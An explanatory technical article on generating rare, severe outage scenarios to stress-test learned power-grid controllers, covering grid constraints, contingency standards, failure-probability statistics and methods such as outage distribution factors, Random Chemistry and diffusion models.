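# Generating rare and extreme contingencies to stress-test learned grid controllers

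## What is tested, and what a test scenario contains

A learned grid controller is a program that uses a model, trained on data or in simulation, to choose actions on an electricity network, such as switching a line, changing the output of a power station or disconnecting customers. Before relying on one, a grid operator would need to know how it behaves when the grid is in serious trouble, which is rare. Years of records may hold thousands of routine outages but no storm that took out five major lines in an hour. Testers therefore construct such events and run the controller against them in a simulator.

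### How a grid stays within its limits

A transmission grid carries power over long distances, at roughly 100,000 to 765,000 volts, to substations where transformers lower the voltage for local distribution. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists three constraints that grid operators must always respect: generation matches load, voltage stays within a safe range, and each line stays within its thermal limit. Similar constraints appear among the seven reliability concepts in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report on the 2003 North American blackout.

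The grid stores almost no energy, so generation and load must match from second to second. When load exceeds generation, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current falls, so frequency indicates whether the two are in balance. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) sets the legal limits in the European Union. For continental Europe, its annexes give a standard range of 50 millihertz either side of the nominal frequency and a maximum instantaneous deviation of 800 millihertz. On the highest-voltage lines, voltage may vary between 90% and 105% of its reference value. Voltage depends largely on the local supply of reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth between equipment and network without doing net work.

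Power lines have a thermal limit because a line that carries too much current heats up and sags, possibly close enough to the ground to be dangerous. Sensors therefore disconnect ("trip") a line automatically once its flow has exceeded the limit for a given time, as the tutorial *Power Grid 101* describes. Operators try to reroute the flow before that happens.

Rerouting is needed because nobody can send power from a chosen generator to a chosen town. Power spreads over all available paths in proportions set by the physics of the network, and when one path is lost, it spreads over the rest. Suppose three identical lines join two substations, each carrying 60 megawatts (MW) against a limit of 80. If one trips, the other two carry 90 each, so both exceed their limit although neither has a fault. If they trip as well, the power shifts to other lines and may overload them too. A sequence like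 this, in which each outage makes further outages more likely, is called a cascade.

In a real network the shares are uneven, and engineers estimate them with line-outage distribution factors. The factor L(ℓ,e) is the change in flow on line ℓ per megawatt that line e carried before it was lost:

new flow on ℓ = old flow on ℓ + L(ℓ,e) × old flow on e

In the example L is 0.5, and 60 + 0.5 × 60 gives 90. The formula belongs to DC power flow, which, despite its name, is a linear approximation for alternating current. It neglects reactive power, voltage variation and losses, and gives only active power flows. AC power flow uses the full nonlinear equations, which also give voltages and reactive power, but a computer has to solve them by successive approximation. DC power flow is fast enough to screen very large numbers of outages, but a grid on the edge of voltage collapse can look healthy in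 it. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) uses linear factors to generate candidate actions and then checks them with AC simulation.

### Contingencies and the security boundary

A contingency is the unplanned loss of one or more pieces of grid equipment. The operating point is the grid's loads, generation, voltages and in-service equipment before the contingency. A grid of N elements meets the N-1 criterion at an operating point if it can lose any one element and still stay within its limits. N-k refers to the loss of k elements together.

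The definitions on EUR-Lex further divide contingencies into three classes. An ordinary contingency is the loss of a single branch or injection. An exceptional contingency is several simultaneous losses with a common cause, such as the loss of two circuits when one tower falls. An out-of-range contingency is either several simultaneous losses without a common cause or a loss of generation larger than the system's reserves are sized to cover. Planners usually exclude out-of-range contingencies because they are rare and their effects are hard to predict, which are also the reasons to test a controller on them.

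For a given set of contingencies, the security boundary separates the operating points that survive from those that do not. Its position depends on who or what takes the remedial actions, as well as on the wires. Under the European rules, a system is in the normal state only if it will stay within its limits "after the activation of remedial actions" for every contingency on the operator's list. If the available remedial actions would not suffice, the system is in the alert state, even though no limit is broken yet. Depending on how good it is, a learned controller may secure more or fewer operating points than human operators would, so the boundary that engineers computed for those operators may be wrong for a grid it controls.

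### What learned controllers are proposed for

*Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) classifies grid control by whether its flexibility comes from generation, load, or the network itself. Researchers have proposed learned controllers in all three classes.

Changing the topology means opening or closing lines, or splitting a substation so that its equipment connects to two separate busbars (the conductors that join equipment inside a substation) instead of one. This costs very little because the breakers already exist, but there can be a very large number of options. A substation with four lines, two generators and one load can be reconfigured in 55 ways. In the larger grids of *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed with grid operators, a single substation can have more than 65,000 configurations. Conventional optimisation struggles to search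 that many options in the minutes available, which is the main argument for a trained model that can propose an action almost at once. Redispatch, which changes the planned output of generators, and curtailment, which holds wind or solar output below what the weather allows, both cost money.

Emergency load shedding disconnects some customers, often within seconds, to keep the rest supplied when voltage or frequency is collapsing. Voltage control adjusts generator set-points, transformers and reactive-power devices. These two tasks need different tests from the first two. Van der Sar and colleagues point out that in the competitions built on Grid2Op, the open-source simulator of the French operator RTE, the simulator itself controls voltage and balances generation and load. Doing well in them therefore shows that a controller can relieve overloaded lines, but not how it would handle a falling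 voltage.

Most of these controllers learn by reinforcement learning. The program observes the state of a simulated grid, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and observes the next state. Over many repetitions it adjusts its policy, the rule that maps states to actions (usually a neural network), so as to raise the expected value of the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In *RL2Grid* the reward combines a bonus for each step survived, a term for spare capacity on the lines and a penalty for costs. An expected value weights each situation by how often training produced it. A situation that came up once in a million steps will normally have had little influence on the policy, and what the controller does there is largely extrapolation.

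### The parts of a scenario

A scenario is one complete test case. The tester sets an operating point, an initiating event, and how load and weather change afterward. The run then determines how the protection system and the controller respond.

The operating point alone can determine whether an outage is dangerous, since losing a given line may be harmless at four in the morning but dangerous at the evening peak. For the initiating event, the tester has to specify which elements fail, when, and for how long. Later load and weather also matter because a grid that survives the first ten minutes may fail three hours later, when the wind drops or people come home and turn on the heating. When resetting a run in Grid2Op, the tester can set a time series of load and generation, an initial state (with one line already out, for instance) and a random seed that fixes the chance events.

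Unlike protection, which follows fixed settings, the controller acts on observations that may differ from the true state of the grid, so a test also has to specify the quality of those observations. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) treats observation quality as a separate variable. When load measurements were noisy, statistically corrected load estimates substantially extended survival, even though the hand-written control rule was unchanged. The study's second experiment trains a policy, freezes it, and tests it under stronger load uncertainty than in training.

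### One scenario, from line trip to score

Krame Kadurha and colleagues tested their controller on a benchmark that shows how a run unfolds. Their controller has no learned decision rule, but the benchmark's rules are the same for learned controllers. The grid has 118 buses (connection nodes), 186 lines and 62 generators, and a run covers one week in five-minute steps. A component called the opponent can disconnect any of 22 lines without warning. The example below follows the benchmark's rules, but its clock times and loadings are only illustrative.

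At 18:00 the opponent disconnects line A. Grid2Op loads the demand and generation for that step, checks that the generators can reach the required outputs, and solves the AC power flow without A. Line B is now at 112% of its limit. Protection trips a line immediately only if it exceeds 200%, so B stays in service and its overload counter goes to one. The controller then receives the new state.

If the controller does nothing, line B is still above its limit at 18:05 and 18:10. Protection allows three overloaded steps in a row, then trips B at 18:15 because the overload remains. Before moving on to 18:20, the simulator solves the power flow again without B, finds line C at 210%, trips C immediately and solves once more. The solver finds no solution, so the run ends.

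Now suppose the controller responds to the first overload by splitting a substation near B. At 18:05 the loading of B is 97% and its counter returns to zero. The controller may not change that substation again for three steps. Line A becomes available about two hours later, which is the average length of an attack. The controller reconnects it, and the week-long scenario continues.

Each run's score is 0.8 times an operation score plus 0.2 times a low-carbon score, both between −100 and 100. The operation score falls as the total cost of energy losses, flexibility such as redispatch, and the blackout if the run ends early goes up. It is −100 for immediate failure and 0 for a controller that never acts. The low-carbon score rises with the share of available renewable energy that the grid uses.

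### What counts as failure, and three questions about it

A controller failure is a run that ends in a specified bad outcome, such as losing more than a set amount of load, while the controller is acting. Benchmarks specify different outcomes. In van der Sar and colleagues' work, the game ends when the network splits or a load or generator is cut off. Marchesini and colleagues describe the grid as collapsing when total demand goes unmet or parts of the grid become disconnected. In Krame Kadurha and colleagues' runs, an episode also ends if the requested redispatch is infeasible, meaning no set of generator outputs satisfies output limits, ramp limits and power balance together.

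That last rule can account for most failures. One reference program, an optimiser that used the DC approximation and did not check its actions in simulation, completed only 70 of 764 runs, and 485 of its 694 failures were due to infeasible redispatch. An operator of a real grid would have other options in that position, such as shedding a little load, so these 485 failures are evidence of bad control but would not necessarily have been blackouts.

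A campaign is the full set of simulated runs used to support a claim about a controller, and it can have any of three goals. In what follows, C(x) is the load lost in scenario x with the controller acting, and c is the amount of lost load that counts as failure.

- Does any failure exist? That is, does some plausible x have C(x) > c? A single such case settles the question, and nobody needs to know how likely it was. A search that finds none leaves the question open.
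- How probable is failure? This is P(C(X) > c), where X is a scenario drawn at random. It has no value until someone states the distribution from which X comes.
- How bad is failure? One measure is the average of C(X) over the runs that fail.

A controller that fails more often can still have a lower expected loss. Suppose one controller fails in one storm out of 1,000 and loses 10,000 MW when it does, while another fails in ten out of 1,000 and loses 100 MW each time. The second fails ten times as often, but its expected loss is 1 MW per storm, compared with 10 MW for the first.

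Benchmark scores don't separate these questions. The controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues completed 184 of 208 runs in the validation phase and 189 of 208 in the final test, yet its score fell from 72.93 to 64.39, and its designers have not isolated the cause. The 9% failure rate in the final test is not a probability of failure for any real grid, because the simulated opponent is scheduled to attack each region about every 32 hours and picks the most heavily loaded line on its list four times as often as the least loaded. The simulator also stops when a collapse begins, so it can't show whether the blackout would have reached one town or the whole country.

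### Why a recorded outcome cannot simply be reused

A controller can't be tested reliably by giving it data from a recorded disturbance and comparing its choices with what happened, because the rest of the recording no longer applies after its first action. If the controller opens a line two minutes before another line tripped in the record, the flows change and that trip may not occur, or a different line may trip instead. A record of the Iberian blackout of April 2025, for example, contains only the voltages that followed from the actions people and machines took that day.

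A tester can reuse the weather, the underlying demand and the external faults from the record, because the controller could not have influenced them. The tester must recompute flows, voltages, later trips and lost load. Grid2Op makes this division explicit. Its time series describe what producers and consumers would do on a grid without any constraints, and the simulator computes the rest step by step.

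Even the list of initiating events may depend on the controller. Krame Kadurha and colleagues found that the opponent in their benchmark cancels an attack on a region if one of the attackable lines there is already out of service, so they had the controller keep one such line open in each region whenever loading allowed. Over the same 764 scenarios, with the same random seeds and therefore the same attack schedules, the controller faced 62 attacks and completed 706 runs with these deliberate openings, compared with 2,378 attacks and 679 completed runs without them. This gain would vanish outside the benchmark, because an open line does not prevent a storm from hitting the region. But real initiating events can also depend on the controller. A line that one controller loads heavily on a hot afternoon sags further, and is more likely to touch a tree, than it would under a controller that loads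 it less.

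## How many simulated runs it takes to bound a failure probability

To find out how likely a controller is to fail, a tester specifies a distribution of scenarios, draws scenarios from it at random and runs the controller on each. Let p be the unknown probability that a run fails, which is P(C(X) > c) in the notation above. The basic theory assumes that the runs are independent and that the controller stays the same throughout. Its results hold for the specified distribution, which may differ from the distribution of real outages.

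### Campaigns without a failure

The probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a campaign without failures would be very unlikely, so a clean campaign is evidence against large values of p. The usual convention rejects every value of p for which a clean campaign would have had less than a 5% chance. The largest value that remains is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

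For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 runs without a failure, the bound is still about 3%, and *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* notes that this is sometimes too weak to call a system safe.

The same equation gives the number of clean runs, n, needed to bound the failure probability at p, which is n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies it to software that judges whether a shopper is under age, and finds that it takes about 60 clean trials to bound the failure probability at 5%, 600 for 0.5% and 1,500 for 0.2%. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 clean runs.

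Grid benchmarks are much smaller than that. If a controller had completed all 208 weeks in the final test that Krame Kadurha and colleagues used, the upper bound on its failure probability would have been 1.4% per week, or one failed week in 70.

The 95% means that a controller with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or higher per run has at least a 95% chance of failing one or more times in 30,000 runs. It is not the probability that a controller which completes those runs without a failure is safe. That probability also depends on how plausible it was before the test that the controller was safe.

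Training can easily produce programs that fail too rarely for ordinary testing to catch. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained programs to keep a simulated humanoid standing, and a typical one fell about once in 110,000 runs. Random testing would need more than 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of producing a single fall, which is more runs than the training used.

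### When some runs fail

If k of the n runs fail, the standard 95% interval for p is the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its lower limit is the value of p at which k or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the value at which k or fewer would. The controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues failed in 19 of the 208 final runs, or 9.1%. If those runs were independent, the 95% interval is 5.6% to 13.9%. The 11.5% failure rate in the validation phase lies inside it, so the apparent improvement in completed runs could easily be due to chance.

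Many people use the normal approximation, which takes the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors. If no run fails, this interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that failure is impossible. *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008) warns that for rare events the interval's actual coverage can fall well below the nominal level, even in very large samples. Clopper-Pearson intervals always have at least their nominal coverage, but *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) notes that they tend to be wider than necessary when the observed rate is near 0 or 1.

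A tester who needs only an upper bound can put the whole 5% error probability on that side. Supporting a bound of 1 in 10,000 then takes about 47,000 runs if the plan allows one failure and about 63,000 if it allows two. The tester has to choose the plan in advance. If a team plans 30,000 clean runs but extends the campaign to 47,000 if it sees exactly one failure, a controller with a true failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would pass at one stage or the other 7.6% of the time, not 5%.

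### How many failures make an estimate

The true probability of failure may be far below an upper bound, so a tester who wants to estimate it needs to observe some failures. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2013), in *How Many Occurrences of Rare Blackout Events Are Needed*, found that 11 occurrences are enough to estimate a rare event's probability to within a factor of 2, at 95% confidence.

The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives nearly the same figure. If the expected number of failures is np, the standard deviation of the count is √(np). The relative error is therefore about 1/√k, where k is the number of observed failures, and depends on k rather than the number of runs. For 11 observed failures, the 95% Poisson interval for the expected count runs from 5.5 to 19.7, or from half to 1.8 times the observed count. For ten failures, the lower end is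 4.8, which is less than half. *Reliability Analysis of Electric Power Systems Using an Object-oriented Hybrid Modeling Approach* (2012) uses this type of interval for the number of blackouts per simulated year.

If p is 1 in 10,000, a campaign needs about 110,000 runs to expect 11 failures, nearly four times as many as for the zero-failure bound. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or about a million runs. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) requires 200 large events for the same precision in a resilience index based on utility outage data. Sampling methods that produce failures more often, and correct the estimate for it, can reduce the number of runs considerably.

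Counting failures is also not enough to estimate how much load the controller loses on average. Tindemans and Strbac (2013), in *Robust estimation of risks from small samples*, drew 10,000 samples of 50 values each from a skewed distribution with an added 1% chance of the worst possible loss. Two common methods, Student's t and the bootstrap, gave 95% intervals that contained the true mean only about 69% and 70% of the time, because about 60% of such samples contain none of the added extreme losses and neither method allows for a loss missing from the sample. Their own method leaves room for an unseen value anywhere up to the maximum. Its intervals contained the true mean 98.8% of the time, but the upper limit was typically twice as high. When they applied it to a simple 1,000-node grid, with 40,000 simulated multiple-line outages, the upper limit on expected lost load was still about 35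 times the lower limit.

### From a bound per event to a bound per year

Operators and regulators usually think in years, so a bound on the failure probability per event has to be multiplied by the number of events a year. Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu (2024), in *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale*, counted about 623 outage events a year on the Bonneville Power Administration's network in the north-western United States. If the controller fails in at most 1 in 10,000 of them, the expected number of failures is at most 623 × 0.0001, or about 0.06 a year, which is an average of at most one every 16 years.

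| Bound per event | Clean runs needed (95%) | Expected failures per year, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 0.62 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 0.062 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 0.0062 |

A target of one failure per century would take about 187,000 clean runs.

The multiplication is valid even if the events in a year are related, because expected values add regardless. But the campaign has to draw events in the proportions in which they occur. About 93% of the Bonneville events involved a single line, and only 2% involved three or more. If a campaign simulated only events with three or more lines, its bound would apply to about 12 events a year, and the other 611 would be untested.

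The definition of an event matters too. In the count of 623, an event is a connected group of lines whose outages start in the same minute. Zhou, Dobson and colleagues (2019), in *A Markovian influence graph formed from utility line outage data*, start a new cascade only after at least an hour without an outage, so one cascade can contain several events. The second event in a storm hits a grid already weakened by the first, which is never tested if every run starts from an intact grid and simulates a single event. It is safer to treat the whole storm as one scenario and multiply the failure probability per storm by the number of storms a year.

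The rate may also change over time. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, examined 22 years of blackout reports and found that the times between blackouts were consistent with blackouts starting at random, at a slowly changing rate. An average over past years can therefore be out of date. The calculation also leaves out failures that a controller causes when there is no outage to respond to, which require simulated runs of ordinary operation.

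### Runs that share weather, load or time

Thirty thousand different weeks would be more than 570 years of weather, so a real campaign will probably reuse its weeks. Suppose it combines 300 weeks of weather and load with 100 random outage sequences each. If a week is dangerous, many of its 100 runs may fail together, and if it is mild, they may all succeed. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

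effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between failures within a group. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 30,000 runs provide as much information as about 2,750 independent ones, and the bound weakens from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 900.

A dataset's effective size depends on what is being estimated. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,000 grouped rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating a median, but 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. It also cautions that the formula for effective size matches variances only approximately and gives no exact guarantee.

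When several groups contain failures, the tester can estimate the variance of the failure rate from the differences between groups, then use it to calculate the effective sample size for the interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes this procedure for nested data. The procedure doesn't work when there are no failures, because the observed rate and its estimated variance are both zero and the formula becomes 0/0. The tester can then count whole weeks instead of runs. If none of 300 independently drawn weeks contained a failure, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, however correlated the runs within each week are. This bound is a hundred times weaker than the naive one, which treats every run as independent. Using the same computing time to simulate more weeks with fewer runs each would tighten it.

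Counting time steps as samples is a more extreme version of the same mistake. A week has 2,016 five-minute steps, so 208 clean weeks contain 419,328 steps, and the rule of three gives a bound of 1 in 140,000 per step. Multiplying by the 2,016 steps in a week gives 1.4% per week, the same bound the 208 runs gave. The error is to quote the per-step number as if it applied to each outage or storm. Defining failure for the whole run and counting runs avoids this error.

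### Choosing and retraining controllers

The theory also assumes that the test results played no part in choosing the controller. Suppose a team trains 50 controllers, each of which fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 runs, and tests each on 30,000 scenarios. Each controller has about a 5% chance of passing every scenario. If their results are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one does, and the team will wrongly report that it fails no more than once in 10,000 runs.

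The team can avoid this by choosing a controller on one set of scenarios and testing it once on a separate set. Or it can divide the 5% by 50 and require 0.1% for each controller, which raises the number of clean runs required from 30,000 to about 69,000. This correction works even if all 50 controllers face the same scenarios. Using a separate test set takes fewer runs if the selection stage can be small, but a small selection stage may not distinguish the candidates. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of their humanoid controller, saved at different points in training, and 36 of them had never failed by the end of random testing. They also found that reliability did not improve steadily with training, so a bound for one version does not carry over to a later one.

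Adjusting a setting after the test, such as the line loading at which a grid controller starts to act, has a similar effect. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues acknowledge that their method can make reliability look better than it is, because they set the software's decision threshold after seeing the test results. They write that developers could fix the threshold beforehand, but there would then have to be a procedure for what follows a failed test.

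After a learned controller fails a scenario, the team usually retrains it. If they add that scenario to the training data and repeat the old campaign, a result with no failures shows only that the controller now handles those particular scenarios, which it may have learned individually. Uesato and colleagues replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. For one humanoid controller, this found no failures, although random testing did. Old failures are useful for checking that a known fault has not returned, but the probability bound requires new scenarios.

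Even if each version is tested on new scenarios, repeated attempts raise the chance that an inadequate one passes. If ten successive versions each have a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and each gets a fresh 5% test, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The team can divide the 5% among the attempts in advance, giving 2.5% to the first, 1.25% to the second and half the previous share to each later one. This keeps the total chance of a false pass below 5% however many attempts there are. For a bound of 1 in 10,000, the first attempt then needs about 37,000 runs without a failure, the second 44,000 and the third 51,000, all on scenarios that no earlier version has been tested on.

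## Listing and ranking combinations of outages

Most outages drawn at random from a realistic distribution are harmless. To find severe ones, a tester can list the combinations of equipment that might fail together, rank them by the damage they would do, and run the controller on the worst. The main obstacle to this method is that the list is very long.

### How fast the list grows

A grid with N elements has N(N − 1)/2 pairs and N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 triples. The IEEE 39-bus system, a standard test grid, has 46 branches (lines and transformers), which give 1,035 pairs, 15,180 triples and about 9.4 million sets of six. A grid of 10,000 elements has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples.

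Gràcia-Calvo, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks*, simulated every single and double outage of lines, transformers and generators on a 118-bus test grid. Counting each pair in both orders, this made 57,122 cases and took about five hours on 384 processor cores. Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, used a simpler simulator on a model of the Polish grid with 2,896 branches, and each run took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds on a laptop. At 0.4 seconds each, the 4.2 million pairs would take 19 days and the 4 billion triples 51 years. *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (2019) also describes exhaustive search as feasible for pairs but intractable for larger sets in large systems. The results hold for only one operating point, so the search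 must be repeated when load or generation changes.

### The combinations that planners must study

Planners keep the list short by choosing combinations of outages with a known mechanism. In North America, the categories come from *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, a mandatory standard of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The version in the table, TPL-001-5.1, took effect in July 2023.

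| Category | Event | May the plan shed load? |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | None: the intact system | No |
| P1 | Loss of one generator, circuit, transformer, shunt device or pole of a DC line | No, with a narrow exception |
| P2 | A line section opens without a fault, or a fault hits a busbar or the inside of a breaker | Depends on the fault and the voltage |
| P3 | Loss of a generator, system adjustments, then loss of another element | No, with a narrow exception |
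| P4 | A fault, and a breaker that sticks | Mostly only at 300 kilovolts or below |
| P5 | A fault, and a protection component without a backup fails | Only at 300 kilovolts or below |
| P6 | Loss of a circuit, transformer, shunt device or DC pole, system adjustments, then loss of another | Yes |
| P7 | Loss of two adjacent circuits on one structure, or of a two-pole DC line | Yes |

If the system fails one of these tests, the planner must produce a plan to correct it. The standard lists extreme events separately. Local ones include the loss of a substation, a tower line with three or more circuits, all lines on one right-of-way, or every unit at a power station. Wide-area ones include wildfires, hurricanes, a successful cyber attack, and the loss of two power stations because a gas pipeline or cooling water source fails. Stability studies add three-phase faults that last too long because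 a breaker sticks or protection fails.

Planners only have to simulate the extreme events they expect to have the more severe effects, and they must record why they chose them. If a simulated event causes a cascade, they must evaluate actions that would make it less likely or less harmful, but the standard doesn't require them to take any.

Losing two elements before anyone has adjusted the system is an extreme event. If there is time for adjustments between the two losses, they belong to P3 or P6. A learned controller that secures the grid again within a minute could therefore turn some extreme events into ordinary planning events, so a test should vary the interval between the two outages. No category specifically requires three unrelated outages.

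The standard is being revised to deal with solar, wind and battery plants that connect through power electronics. Its successor, TPL-001-6, had passed its ballot by July 2026, according to ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026). NERC's *Project 2025-04 Order No. 901 Planning Studies* gives 4 November 2026 as the deadline for filing it with the federal regulator. A separate standard, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events*, has its own contingency table.

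### Calculating flows after an outage

Line-outage distribution factors make each case much cheaper, because a single model of the intact grid yields all of them. To find L(ℓ,e), an engineer injects 1 MW at one end of line e in the model and withdraws it at the other end. If φ(ℓ) is the part that flows over line ℓ and φ(e) the part that flows over e itself, then

L(ℓ,e) = φ(ℓ) / [1 − φ(e)]

Suppose four lines join two substations and carry 600 MW. Lines A and B have half the reactance of C and D, so A and B carry 200 MW each and C and D carry 100 MW each. The limits are 320 MW each for A and B and 220 MW each for C and D. A and B each carry 1/3 of every MW injected at one end, and C and D each carry 1/6. So L(B,A) is (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5 and L(C,A) is (1/6)/(2/3) = 0.25. If A trips, B rises to 200 + 0.5 × 200 = 300 MW, and C and D rise to 150 MW each. The grid survives this and the loss of any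 other single line.

For the loss of both A and B, it is tempting to add the two effects. That gives 100 + 50 + 50 = 200 MW on C, which is within the limit. But the factor for A assumes that B is still there to take half of A's power, and vice versa. The correct method first finds the flows F(A) and F(B) that the lines would carry after taking on each other's power:

F(A) = 200 + 0.5 F(B) and F(B) = 200 + 0.5 F(A)

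Both are 400 MW. The flow on C is then 100 + 0.25 × 400 + 0.25 × 400 = 300 MW, or 136% of its limit. This is as expected, since C and D must share the 600 MW. Within the DC approximation, the method is exact for any pair that leaves the grid connected. If the pair splits the grid, the two equations have no unique solution, and the program can use this to detect the split.

### Ranking indices

To sort thousands of cases, a screening program reduces each to one number, a performance index. A common form adds up the loading of all lines, raised to an even power p:

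index = Σ (flow on line ℓ / limit of line ℓ)^p

Suppose one outage leaves ten lines at 90% of their limits, and another leaves one line at 130% and nine at 50%. If the score is the sum of each line's loading, as a fraction of its limit, raised to the power p, then p = 2 wrongly ranks the harmless case first, at 8.1 against 3.9 for the overload. Raising p to 8 corrects the order, with scores of 4.3 and 8.2. But on a grid with 100 lines, an outage that leaves all of them at 90% scores 43 and again outranks the single overload. Counting only the excess above each limit avoids this problem but ignores what happens after the outage, so a slight overload that starts a cascade can rank below a large one that the controller relieves in a minute.

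*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, June 2026) compared several rankings as part of a benchmark for AI agents that use engineering tools. It computed the severity of all 1,035 pairs of outages at eight operating points of the 39-bus grid, using DC power flow. Severity was the sum of overloads plus a penalty for splitting the grid. Each method could check 80 pairs and report 20.

| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs found | Worst pair found, as a share of the true worst severity |
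|---|---|---|
| Loading of the removed lines before the outage | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 as an agent | 30% | 96% |
| Three rankings combined | 22.5% | 100% |
| Approximate outage factors | 8% | 90% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% |
| Number of connections at the line ends | 0% | 35% |

Ranking by approximate outage factors did no better than chance. The exact calculation for pairs would have reproduced the benchmark's DC overloads wherever the grid stayed connected, so the approximation is probably at fault, not the factors themselves. The combined ranking always found the worst pair but missed most of the other dangerous pairs, so it is good enough for a tester who needs only one failure but not for one who wants to count the dangerous pairs.

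GPT-5.5, no longer OpenAI's newest model, did best of the four language models in the benchmark, but its results varied widely between operating points. Qwen3.5 scored the same as the approximate factors. Mistral-Nemo stopped after 28 checks on average and found about 1% of the worst pairs. Command-R checked 13% of the worst pairs but usually failed to submit its report, so only 2% counted.

An index can also mislead when it includes probabilities. Gràcia-Calvo and colleagues ranked equipment by its contribution to severe failures. For each element, they summed the products of failure rates for all severe pairs that include it, and added the element's own failure rate if its loss alone is severe. Several lines scored about 1.47 severe failures a year, although each line fails only once in 20 years. The formula omits the time that an element stays out of service, which is needed to convert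 the product of two annual rates into a frequency. The top value, 1.472, is exactly what the formula gives for a line whose loss alone is severe, if every pair containing it is also severe and is counted in both orders: 0.05 + 2 × 0.05 × 14.22, where 14.22 is the sum of all other failure rates. The top of the ranking therefore seems to consist of lines that already fail an N-1 test, rather than the hidden interactions that a study of pairs is meant to reveal.

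### Shrinking a large outage to a minimal one

Random Chemistry finds dangerous sets of outages without ranking anything. Rezaei and colleagues define a blackout as the loss of at least 5% of load, and look for minimal sets, which cause a blackout but would not if any one outage were left out. The search first removes 80 random branches, which nearly always causes a blackout. It then tries random subsets of 40 until one also causes a blackout, and continues with 20, 14, 10, 7 and 5. If 20 tries at any size all fail, it starts over with a new set of 80. Once it has five branches, it tests every pair, then every triple and so on, until it finds the smallest set that still causes a blackout.

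On the Polish grid, each success took about 47 simulations, counting failed attempts. The search found 540 minimal pairs, and an exhaustive check confirmed that there were no more. Only about one pair in 7,800 is minimal, so random testing would take thousands of simulations to find each one. The search also found 38,212 minimal triples. Rezaei and colleagues used how often the search returned sets it had already found to estimate a total of about 64,000, so about 40% were still missing.

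They attribute 99.2% of the total blackout risk to the minimal pairs. This figure depends on their assumptions that lines fail independently and that each is out for about an hour a year, which make any given triple thousands of times less likely than a pair. Storms and shared towers violate the independence assumption because they can make several lines fail together. The simulator also uses DC power flow, so it can't find sets of outages that cause voltage collapse.

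A tester could run the same search with a learned controller acting in each simulation. A minimal set would then list only the outages needed to make the controller fail, which is easier to diagnose than a storm with 30 outages. But the search works best if a dangerous set stays dangerous when another outage is added. This was nearly true for the Polish grid without a controller, where adding a third outage to a minimal pair usually changed the size of the blackout by less than 2%. It may not be true with a controller, because an extra outage can trigger an action that happens to save the grid. The search could then discard subsets that contain a real failure.

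### A model that proposes severe outages

Mai, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies*, trained a model to generate severe outages for a given grid state. They first ran AC power flow for many operating points, with the grid intact and with each single outage, and used the results to train a graph neural network (a model that follows the grid's connections) to predict severity. They then used the network to score random combinations of several outages. They kept the highest-scoring combinations, computed their severity with AC power flow, and used them to train a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise step by step into samples like its training data. The diffusion model outputs one number per branch, and the k branches with the largest numbers form the outage.

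The tests covered 200 operating points on each of four standard grids, which had 14 buses (up to 4 simultaneous outages), 39 buses (up to 6), 57 buses (up to 5) and 118 buses (up to 15). For each operating point, the model proposed up to 200 combinations, which were then checked with AC power flow. On the 118-bus grid, the 50 worst had an average severity of about 430, compared with 250 for random combinations, and the whole list averaged 310, compared with 130. The relative advantage was smaller on the 39-bus grid, at 720 compared with 620 for the worst 50 and 620 compared with 400 for the whole list. Across the four grids, the power flow converged for 87.1% of the proposals, and the study classed 90.1% of those as highly severe.

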